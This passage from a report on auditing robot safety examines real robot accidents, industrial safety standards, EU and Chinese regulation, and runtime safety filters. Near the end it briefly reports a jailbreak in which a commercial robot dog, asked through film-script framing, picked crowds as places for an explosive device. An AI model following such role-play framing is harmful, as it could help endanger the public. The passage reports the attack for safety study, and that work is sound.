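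Surroundings can also interfere with sensors. In 2015, a laser-guided forklift in Washington State crushed a warehouse worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018) notes that torn strips of plastic pallet wrapping often blocked these vehicles' sensors. A vehicle that restarts as soon as its sensor is clear will do so while the person who cleared it is still within reach. A robot with a learned network could have the same fault, and recordings made with clean sensors wouldn't reveal it.

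### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The report includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian first. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

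| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
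| +1.83 | The car begins to pull over with her underneath |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car used a deep-learning model to predict how nearby people and vehicles would move, and other software planned the car's path from those predictions. The planning software checked whether anybody's path would conflict with the car's own, but not whether two other road users would hit each other. The predictions indicated that such a collision might happen, but the rest of the software didn't use that information.

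Experts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car should already have treated a pedestrian stranded in traffic as a sign of danger. Koopman also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the network predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

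Exponent's own figures give Koopman some support. By its calculation, a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, and the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that. Two seconds is very little time for a human driver but ought to be enough for a computer.

There is less dispute about the dragging, which Exponent traces through several steps:

1. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car itself hid most of her from its laser sensors. Only a raised leg was in view.
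2. The software's estimate of her position was therefore wrong, and it classified the crash as a side impact.
3. After a side impact, the software was designed to pull the car over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane. It therefore moved off again.

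The car stopped again only because one wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the dragging. Koopman describes the problem as one of "functional insufficiencies", meaning that a system can work as designed and still be inadequate for the situation. Sensor placement is part of the body, so the dragging resulted from the body, the collision software and the map together.

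An audit of the prediction network alone would have missed this. An offline test of the software that tracks people might have found part of it, if somebody had recorded people lying close to the car. But recognising her as a person more reliably wouldn't have helped. According to Exponent, the collision software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, and it got her position wrong.

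The case is still good evidence for inspecting software. An engineer reading the rule for side impacts could have asked, without moving a car, how the car would establish that nobody was underneath it. One such inspection could have protected the whole fleet. NHTSA records that Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the fault could occur after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

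A track test with a dummy lying in front of the car could also have revealed the fault, but only if somebody had thought to run it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact.

The investigation also depended on the software's internal data. Exponent went through its records frame by frame to see what the car had detected and predicted. A street video could not have shown that the software had classified the crash as a side impact.

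### A humanoid hanging from a crane

In 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing while it hung from a small crane. Dynamic Business reported that the robot knocked over equipment and sent boxes flying before the crane came down. The robot weighs 47 kilograms, and New Atlas gives its maximum joint torque as 360 newton metres. At the end of a limb 80 centimetres long, that torque produces a force of 450 newtons, roughly the robot's weight.

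The robot's operator, Cix Liv, first wrote that it had "completely lost his mind", then blamed human error. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes his explanation: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A full-body policy controls all the joints together, partly to keep the robot upright. Liv's policy was probably a learned network, since that is what roboticists usually mean by "policy", but his explanation doesn't confirm this.

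The explanation is plausible. When a robot stands on the floor, pushing down with one foot tilts its trunk. When it hangs from a strap, the same command mostly swings the leg, so the tilt remains and the network keeps sending commands to correct it. The balancing pole failed in a similar way when its motor was too strong. The H1's network and body were unchanged, but each command had a different effect without the floor.

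But Liv's account is only an operator's remark on social media. A loose cable or a faulty tilt sensor might produce a similar video. To check the explanation, somebody would have to suspend the same robot with its motors limited to a low torque, run the same policy and see whether the thrashing returned.

If Liv is right, a network-only audit might have given a warning. An auditor could have recorded sensor readings from a hanging robot, run them through the network and looked for unusually large commands. The recording couldn't have shown whether the movements would grow, but a simulation of the robot with its feet off the ground could easily have shown this.

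An auditor would also have had good reason to test the robot hanging from a gantry, because the *H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a distributor of the robot, lists this as one of two ways to start it up. One possible remedy is to add a few lines of software, outside the network, that prevent a balancing policy from starting until the feet carry weight.

Another H1 had thrashed about on a crane in a Chinese factory in May 2025, close to two people. An explanation also circulated for that video, but Unitree had not confirmed it to New Atlas. The two incidents look alike but may have had different causes.

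### A kick at a children's festival

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a Children's Day event at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), the robot was a Unitree G1, which weighs over 30 kilograms. It was performing a programmed routine inspired by kung fu. The organisers said that the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need hospital treatment.

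Kowal concludes that the robot was apparently carrying out its routine when the child came within reach. On that account, the robot performed the kick correctly, and the failure was letting spectators stand so close. A learned network may have kept the robot balanced during the routine, though Kowal doesn't mention one. Auditing such a network for balance would not have revealed the danger, because a robot that balances well can also kick hard.

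Inspecting the software could still have been useful. If the routine was a fixed sequence, an auditor could have detected from the program alone, without a rollout, that no sensor reading would interrupt a kick. To decide how far back the audience should stand, the auditor would also have needed the length of the robot's leg and the distance it travels during the routine.

Kowal mentions a video from March 2026 of a similar accident, in which a humanoid hit a child in the face during a dance performance, again without serious injury. A whole-robot audit of the June show could have used that incident as a test case.

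### What these cases can test

| Case | Was there a learned network? | What failed or had changed? | Could a network-only audit have found it? | Could a whole-robot audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell, 2018 | None mentioned | A worker entered while the robots were running | No, there was apparently no network to inspect | Yes, by checking access to the cell |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Yes | Sensor view, collision software and map | At most the poor tracking | Yes, with a dummy on the ground |
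| Hanging H1, 2025 | Probably | The feet were off the ground, according to the operator | Perhaps, with recordings from a hanging robot | Yes, by simulating a hanging robot |
| Kick, 2026 | Unknown | A child was within reach of a programmed kick | Only if a network controlled the kick | Yes, by measuring the robot's reach |

The last column overstates the value of whole-robot audits, because the test that would have revealed a danger is easy to name after the accident. An auditor working beforehand has to choose from thousands of possible tests, and may never think to include a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car.

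The table also can't show that network-only audits fail. Two of the four cases may have involved no learned network. The Cruise network predicted other people's movements and didn't control the car directly. The evidence on the H1 is one person's explanation. None of the sources describes a robot that injured somebody after an auditor had examined its policy network and passed it as safe.

A fair test of network inspection would need networks from robots that had caused accidents and from similar robots that hadn't. Auditors would examine the weights without knowing which were which. If they could pick out the networks from robots that had caused accidents more often than chance, inspection would have proved useful on real accidents. Failure could mean that the cause lay outside the networks or that the auditors' methods were too weak.

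Viral videos are a biased sample, so they are a poor basis for such a comparison. Liv asked people to make the H1 video go viral to help pay for repairs. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that attracted attention in August 2026 when it ran into a wall and gave off a shower of sparks while training for a competition. Robots that work for a year without incident don't attract such attention, so these videos can't show what share of humanoids lose control.

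The wording of news reports can also suggest a cause that nobody has established. Herda's *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (2026) calls the kick in Urumqi an unexpected attack, whereas Kowal calls it an accident during a programmed routine. In September 2026, Москва 24's *Гуманоидный робот атаковал инженера во время испытаний в Китае* (2026) likewise used "attacked" for a humanoid that hit an engineer during a test in China. A bad sensor or a fixed routine could equally produce a movement that looks the same on video, but a reader might take this wording to mean that the network had chosen to hurt somebody.

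### Better incident reports

Some improvements to these records would be simple. The US census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne had to search for keywords. Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, is considering adding a code. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for more structured and detailed descriptions in OSHA's severe injury reports. Injury report forms could include, for example, questions about whether the robot used a learned network and whether anybody had recently changed its software, gripper or surroundings.

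Reports that depend on a company's openness need other safeguards. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff didn't point this out in their first meetings with regulators and relied on a video to show it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm had so far found no evidence of intent to mislead. It recommended that a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report, and that Cruise send corrections as it learns more.

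A commissioned investigation has limits too. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Quinn Emanuel's review also excluded the general safety of Cruise's cars.

Public registers can collect scattered cases. The Machine Record accepts a single document from a regulator or court, but requires two independent websites for a case based on news. This rule helps only if the websites have separate sources. Kowal's article on the kick, for instance, credits the technology site Futurism, so the two don't independently confirm the kick.

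The most useful addition to accident records for robots with learned networks would be a preserved copy of the whole system as it was at the time of the accident. This would include the network's weights, the low-level controller's settings, a description of the body, and the sensor recordings from before and after the event. Investigators could then rerun the network on the recorded readings and repeat the event in simulation, changing one thing at a time. For the hanging H1, they could test whether the thrashing stops when the simulated feet touch the floor.

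## What safety standards and whole-robot audits examine

Safety standards for industrial robots already cover the whole installation as well as the machine. The main international standard, ISO 10218, has two parts, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains. Part 1 covers the robot and applies to manufacturers. Part 2 covers the robot's application and its cell, and applies to system integrators, the firms that install robots for customers. The American version adds a third part on how people use the finished cell, according to the US standards body ANSI.

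An arm that meets Part 1 can still be part of an unsafe installation. The integrator might fit it with a blade or leave a gap in the fence wide enough for a person to get through.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, the standard refers to "collaborative applications" instead. The new wording makes sense because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver.

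An integrator normally starts with a hazard analysis, listing everything people do around the robot, including cleaning it and clearing jams, and asking how each task could hurt somebody, how badly and how often. The integrator then removes hazards where possible, perhaps by choosing a lighter arm. Fences and light curtains protect people from much of the remaining danger, and warnings and training come last. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step: engineers assign each safety function an integrity level, a measure of how reliably it has to work.

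Much of this analysis doesn't depend on why the arm moves. A fence keeps visitors out of reach whether a movement comes from a programming error, a bad sensor or a fault in a policy network.

### Limits on contact

Where there is no fence, integrators can limit how hard the robot hits or presses. ISO/TS 15066 listed how much force, pressure and energy different parts of the human body can take. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is

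E = ½mv²

where v is its speed and m its effective mass, the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact. With an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the arm carries 5 joules at 1 metre a second and 20 joules at 2 metres a second, whatever network commands it. If the gripper holds another 5 kilograms, the 5 joules become 7.5.

The force also depends on what the arm hits. Suppose it strikes a hand that gives way like a spring of stiffness k. The peak force is roughly

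F = v√(μk), where μ = m·mₕ / (m + mₕ)

and mₕ is the mass of the hand. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't move away, and μ is simply m. The table assumes a hand of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, which padding on the arm reduces to 10,000.

| Contact with the 10-kilogram arm | Energy that compresses the hand and any padding | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand, 1 m/s | 0.28 joules | 206 newtons |
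| Trapped hand, 1 m/s | 5 joules | 866 newtons |
| Trapped hand, 2 m/s | 20 joules | 1,732 newtons |
| Trapped hand, 1 m/s, padded arm | 5 joules | 316 newtons |

The table beneath the hand more than quadruples the force, although the network and the arm are the same. The shape of the gripper also affects the pressure. A force of 200 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a tenth of the pressure it would produce on an edge of 1 square centimetre.

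An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit. If the limit for a trapped hand were 200 newtons, an unpadded arm could move at no more than 0.23 metres a second. Once the low-level controller enforces that speed, the network can't cause a harder impact of this kind, so the auditor has assurance about one kind of harm without examining the weights. The calculation leaves out any push from the motors after the impact, so the auditor should also measure the force on the real arm. According to ANSI, the 2025 edition includes a method for measuring the greatest force that robots in one of its two classes can exert.

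Contact limits don't cover the heat of a spilled drink. A quarter of a litre of tea moving at 0.25 metres a second has less than a hundredth of a joule of kinetic energy. If the tea is at 80 °C and spills on a child, it can release about 42,000 joules of heat as it cools to 40 °C.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact, and give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They probably overstate the gap, because a hazard analysis can include hot liquids and sharp tools. But an integrator can only analyse jobs somebody has thought of, and a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no fixed list of jobs.

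### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

The emergency stop on a fixed arm typically cuts power to the motors while brakes hold the joints in place. A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power makes it fall. A humanoid weighing 47 kilograms, like Unitree's H1, would release about 415 joules if its centre of mass started 0.9 metres above the floor, 83 times the energy of the arm moving at 1 metre a second. With stiff legs and a starting lean of 3 degrees, it would hit the floor in a little over a second.

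In an emergency stop, the robot could keep its power on and crouch instead. But crouching requires a working balance controller, which may be a learned network, and somebody may have pressed the button because of a fault in that network. Developers could give the robot a separate, simpler controller for crouching, with its own tilt sensor. They could also keep people farther from the robot than its height. If the robot relies on its usual network to crouch, an auditor needs evidence about that network even to approve the emergency stop.

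Existing standards did not cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, according to a proposal submitted to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover these robots, whether they move on legs or wheels.

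ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports a guide's finding that none of five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to robots in homes or to many of those in the theme parks and shops that drove sales in 2026. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid, and it is unclear whether boiling water would count as a dangerous load. Its published scope covers the robot as a whole and doesn't mention neural networks. A second part will cover installation.

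### Legal requirements in Europe and China

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique notes that recent delays to the EU AI Act haven't changed that date. The regulation defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. An assembly that lacks only the software for that application still counts. A robot can therefore be a machine in law before its policy network is installed, but the network alone is not a machine.

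The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that manufacturers must have checked by an outside assessor. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that detects people and stops a robot arm might fall into this category. A policy network that reaches for a cup usually wouldn't, because it performs the robot's task rather than a safety function. Lawyers could also dispute whether a network whose weights stay fixed after training is self-evolving.

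The AI Act would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machines. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved most of them into machinery law. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, concludes that in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as training data, technical documentation and human oversight, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

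Those requirements will apply only if two conditions hold. First, the AI must be a safety component, or its failure must endanger people or property. Second, the machine must belong to a category that needs outside assessment. A policy network might meet the first condition, since a bad movement can injure somebody. However, under the July law, AI used solely for automation doesn't perform a safety function. The UK department expects that relatively few machines currently meet both.

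From January 2027, a manufacturer selling in the EU will have to show that the whole robot is safe, but often won't have to submit separate evidence about the policy network. Exhibitors may demonstrate a robot that doesn't comply if they post a sign disclosing this, but they must still take adequate measures to protect people.

China is preparing rules for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes methods for testing robots' capabilities. On 2 December, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was consulting on plans for a mandatory standard on ethical design and eight others, covering areas such as mechanical and electrical safety. The ethics standard would require every robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. Auditors could use this code to link a test result to a particular machine.

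### Safeguards between the network and the motors

Robot engineers rarely assume that a learned policy will always behave correctly, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). They add safeguards that check or limit the policy's commands while the robot runs. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that safety training can't replace these safeguards, because without them nothing would stop the robot from acting on a wrong decision.

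Such safeguards lie outside the policy network, but each relies on a model of the body. Even a plain speed limit needs one, because controllers measure how fast the joints turn, and the hand's speed also depends on its distance from the joint. A joint turning at 1 radian a second moves a hand 80 centimetres away at 0.8 metres a second. If a new gripper adds 20 centimetres, its tip moves at 1 metre a second and carries 56% more energy for the same effective mass.

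Many arms also detect contact without a sensor in the skin:

1. The low-level controller measures the current in each motor and calculates the torque.
2. A model of the arm gives the torque that the planned movement should need.
3. The controller treats the difference as a force from outside.
4. If this force exceeds a threshold, the controller stops the arm or backs it away.

The model in the second step includes the weight of the arm and its load. If somebody fits a tool that is 2 kilograms heavier and doesn't enter the new weight, the extra weight registers as an outside force of about 20 newtons. The arm may then stop when nothing has touched it. An operator who raises the threshold by 20 newtons to prevent this may also let the arm press 20 newtons harder on a person in some directions.

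A safety filter corrects commands before they reach the motors. One kind uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For an arm that must stay 30 centimetres from a person, h could be d − 0.3, where d is the distance in metres. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α set to 2 per second and the person standing still, the filter works as follows:

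1. It receives the distance d from the robot's sensors.
2. It calculates the highest permitted speed towards the person, 2(d − 0.3). This is 1 metre a second at 80 centimetres, 0.2 at 40 centimetres and zero at 30 centimetres.
3. If the network's command is slower than this, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule.

Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) argues that such filters are better than systems that can only stop the robot, because abrupt stops interrupt work and can damage equipment. Its author runs a company that sells the filters. The company's software has kept an experimental US Air Force aircraft within limits on altitude and acceleration.

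The guarantee holds only if the arm can slow down as fast as the rule demands. At 80 centimetres and 1 metre a second, it must slow by 2 metres a second every second. If a heavy load limits braking to 0.8, the arm needs 62.5 centimetres to stop and ends up 17.5 centimetres from the person. A better formula subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.3 − v²/(2a)

Here *a* is the braking rate. For the loaded arm, this permits a speed of only 0.89 metres a second at a distance of 80 centimetres. Somebody has to measure *a* with the real load, and again as the brakes wear.

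The filter also requires the person's position. A camera and a second neural network often supply it, so an auditor may have to examine the second network as closely as the first.

A filter based only on distance would allow a robot to pour boiling water near a child if the arm kept far enough away. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, a system designed to prevent this kind of problem. A vision-language model examines the scene and writes safety rules, which a filter then enforces. The auditor has to check both the model's rules and the filter, because a filter that perfectly enforces the wrong rule can fail to protect anyone.

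### Tracing a hazard round the loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, helps auditors look for dangers that involve several parts of a robot. The analyst first names the harm to prevent, such as a scald, and draws the control loop with every command and every piece of feedback. The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. For a robot that pours from a kettle, the answers might be:

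| How a command can be unsafe | Example | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs it but doesn't get it | No command to stop when a hand reaches for the mug | The gripper hides the hand from the camera |
| It is wrong for the situation | A command to pour with no mug in place | The network follows a path from training |
| It comes too early or too late | A stop a quarter of a second late | The network runs in a distant data centre |
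| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The kettle stays tilted after the mug is full | No sensor measures the water level |

Finally, the analyst looks for causes anywhere in the loop and decides what evidence would rule each one out. An auditor could look for the second cause in the network's activations. Checking the others requires a camera view, a timing measurement and a list of sensors. STPA therefore helps the auditor decide when inspecting the network is worthwhile.

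STPA also covers dangers that arise when no hardware or software has failed, as in the Cruise dragging. It doesn't produce a failure rate, though, and its results depend on the analyst's imagination. Feng and colleagues note that work in this tradition has concentrated on hardware and basic system software, so people have less experience applying it to large learned networks.

### What to record and when to test again

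The result of a whole-robot audit is of little use unless others can tell which robot it describes. The audit record could include the following:

| Part of the system | Details to record | Changes that call for new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Exact weights, standing instructions, length of action chunks, computer | Retraining, new instructions, a slower connection |
| Low-level controller | Software version, stiffness, limits on speed and torque | Any change to these settings |
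| Body | Serial number, limb lengths, gripper, padding, condition of brakes | A new gripper, a spare part of another size, heavy wear |
| Sensors | Type, position and calibration | A moved or replaced camera |
| Load | Heaviest, hottest and sharpest objects tested | Anything outside that range |
| Surroundings | Floor, lighting, fixed objects, who can come close | A move from a closed warehouse to a shop |

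The record also needs measurements, such as contact force and stopping distance. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often a safety filter keeps the robot within its limits and how quickly a hardware interlock reacts. They also suggest introducing faults on purpose and recording how often the robot recovers and how long it takes.

Developers' published tests cover only part of this. Google's search for hazards inside a video model, for example, gave no contact forces.

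Some changes require repeating only part of the audit. If a developer retrains the network, earlier measurements of contact force at the speed limit still hold, provided the network can't override the limit. The auditor would have to repeat the behaviour tests. A new gripper requires new force measurements and behaviour tests because it changes both the contact and the camera image. If the robot moves to a new building, the auditor should start with the hazard analysis.

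The legal trigger in Europe is narrower. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary to add guards that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A customer who installs different network weights might make a robot more likely to pour tea on somebody without meeting that definition, so an auditor who waited for a substantial modification would miss some changes that matter.

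### Cost, combinations and bad goals

Whole-robot tests are expensive, and Alt and colleagues add that researchers can't ethically reproduce many dangerous situations. Auditors shouldn't test a robot holding a hot kettle next to a real child, for example, but they can use a dummy and cold water. Some physical measurements are also fairly quick. Measuring force at every combination of five arm positions, three loads and three speeds takes 45 measurements, or less than four hours at five minutes each, and most of the results remain useful when the network changes. Demonstrating a low rate of harm through incident-free runs alone takes far longer.

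The number of combinations is a harder problem. Ten grippers, five loads, four floors, three kinds of lighting and 20 versions of the network make 12,000 set-ups. For some hazards, testing the worst case is enough. If the impact is acceptable with the heaviest permitted load at the highest permitted speed, it will also be acceptable with a lighter load at a lower speed, as long as the gripper and the point of contact are the same.

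Balance doesn't follow such a simple pattern. The pole in the earlier example fell both when the motor was too weak and when it was too strong, so testing only the strongest motor would have missed a failure. For hazards like this, auditors need simulation to search the combinations and real trials to check the simulation. They may also have to approve a narrower range of bodies than the manufacturer wants to sell.

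Checking physical limits also can't reveal a bad goal, because a robot could carry out a harmful plan slowly and gently, within every limit on speed and force. Barez describes an experiment in which a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device after researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. Such systems easily refused direct commands to hurt people. To find this fault, an auditor has to try many instructions or examine how the network processes them. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them concentrated on physical safety.

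Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (2026) that robots need layered safeguards that account for context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the three layers they propose. Developers would give the AI explicit written rules, add checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and train networks on data about safe and unsafe actions. Robey and colleagues think shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots because engineers could foresee most of the risks.

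Their case is strong for hazards such as the hot drink, which no force limit would catch, but weaker if the layers share a fault. If three layers each miss 10% of hazards and fail independently, only 0.1% of hazards get past all three. But if all three rely on one camera and 5% of hazards are out of its view, at least 5% get through.

Barez, one of Robey's co-authors, also wants safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong. The two aims partly conflict, because a safeguard that uses no AI, such as a fixed speed limit, can't tell a mug from a child's hand. A robot that pours hot drinks probably needs safeguards both with and without AI, and an auditor should switch off each in turn to find out whether the others still prevent a scald.

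Extra caution can also make a robot less useful. Alt and colleagues cite a benchmark called IS-Bench, where models that had to reason about safety before acting were safer but substantially less capable. An unnecessary stop may be dangerous for a robot that balances, so the auditor has to count false alarms and check what the robot does after each one.
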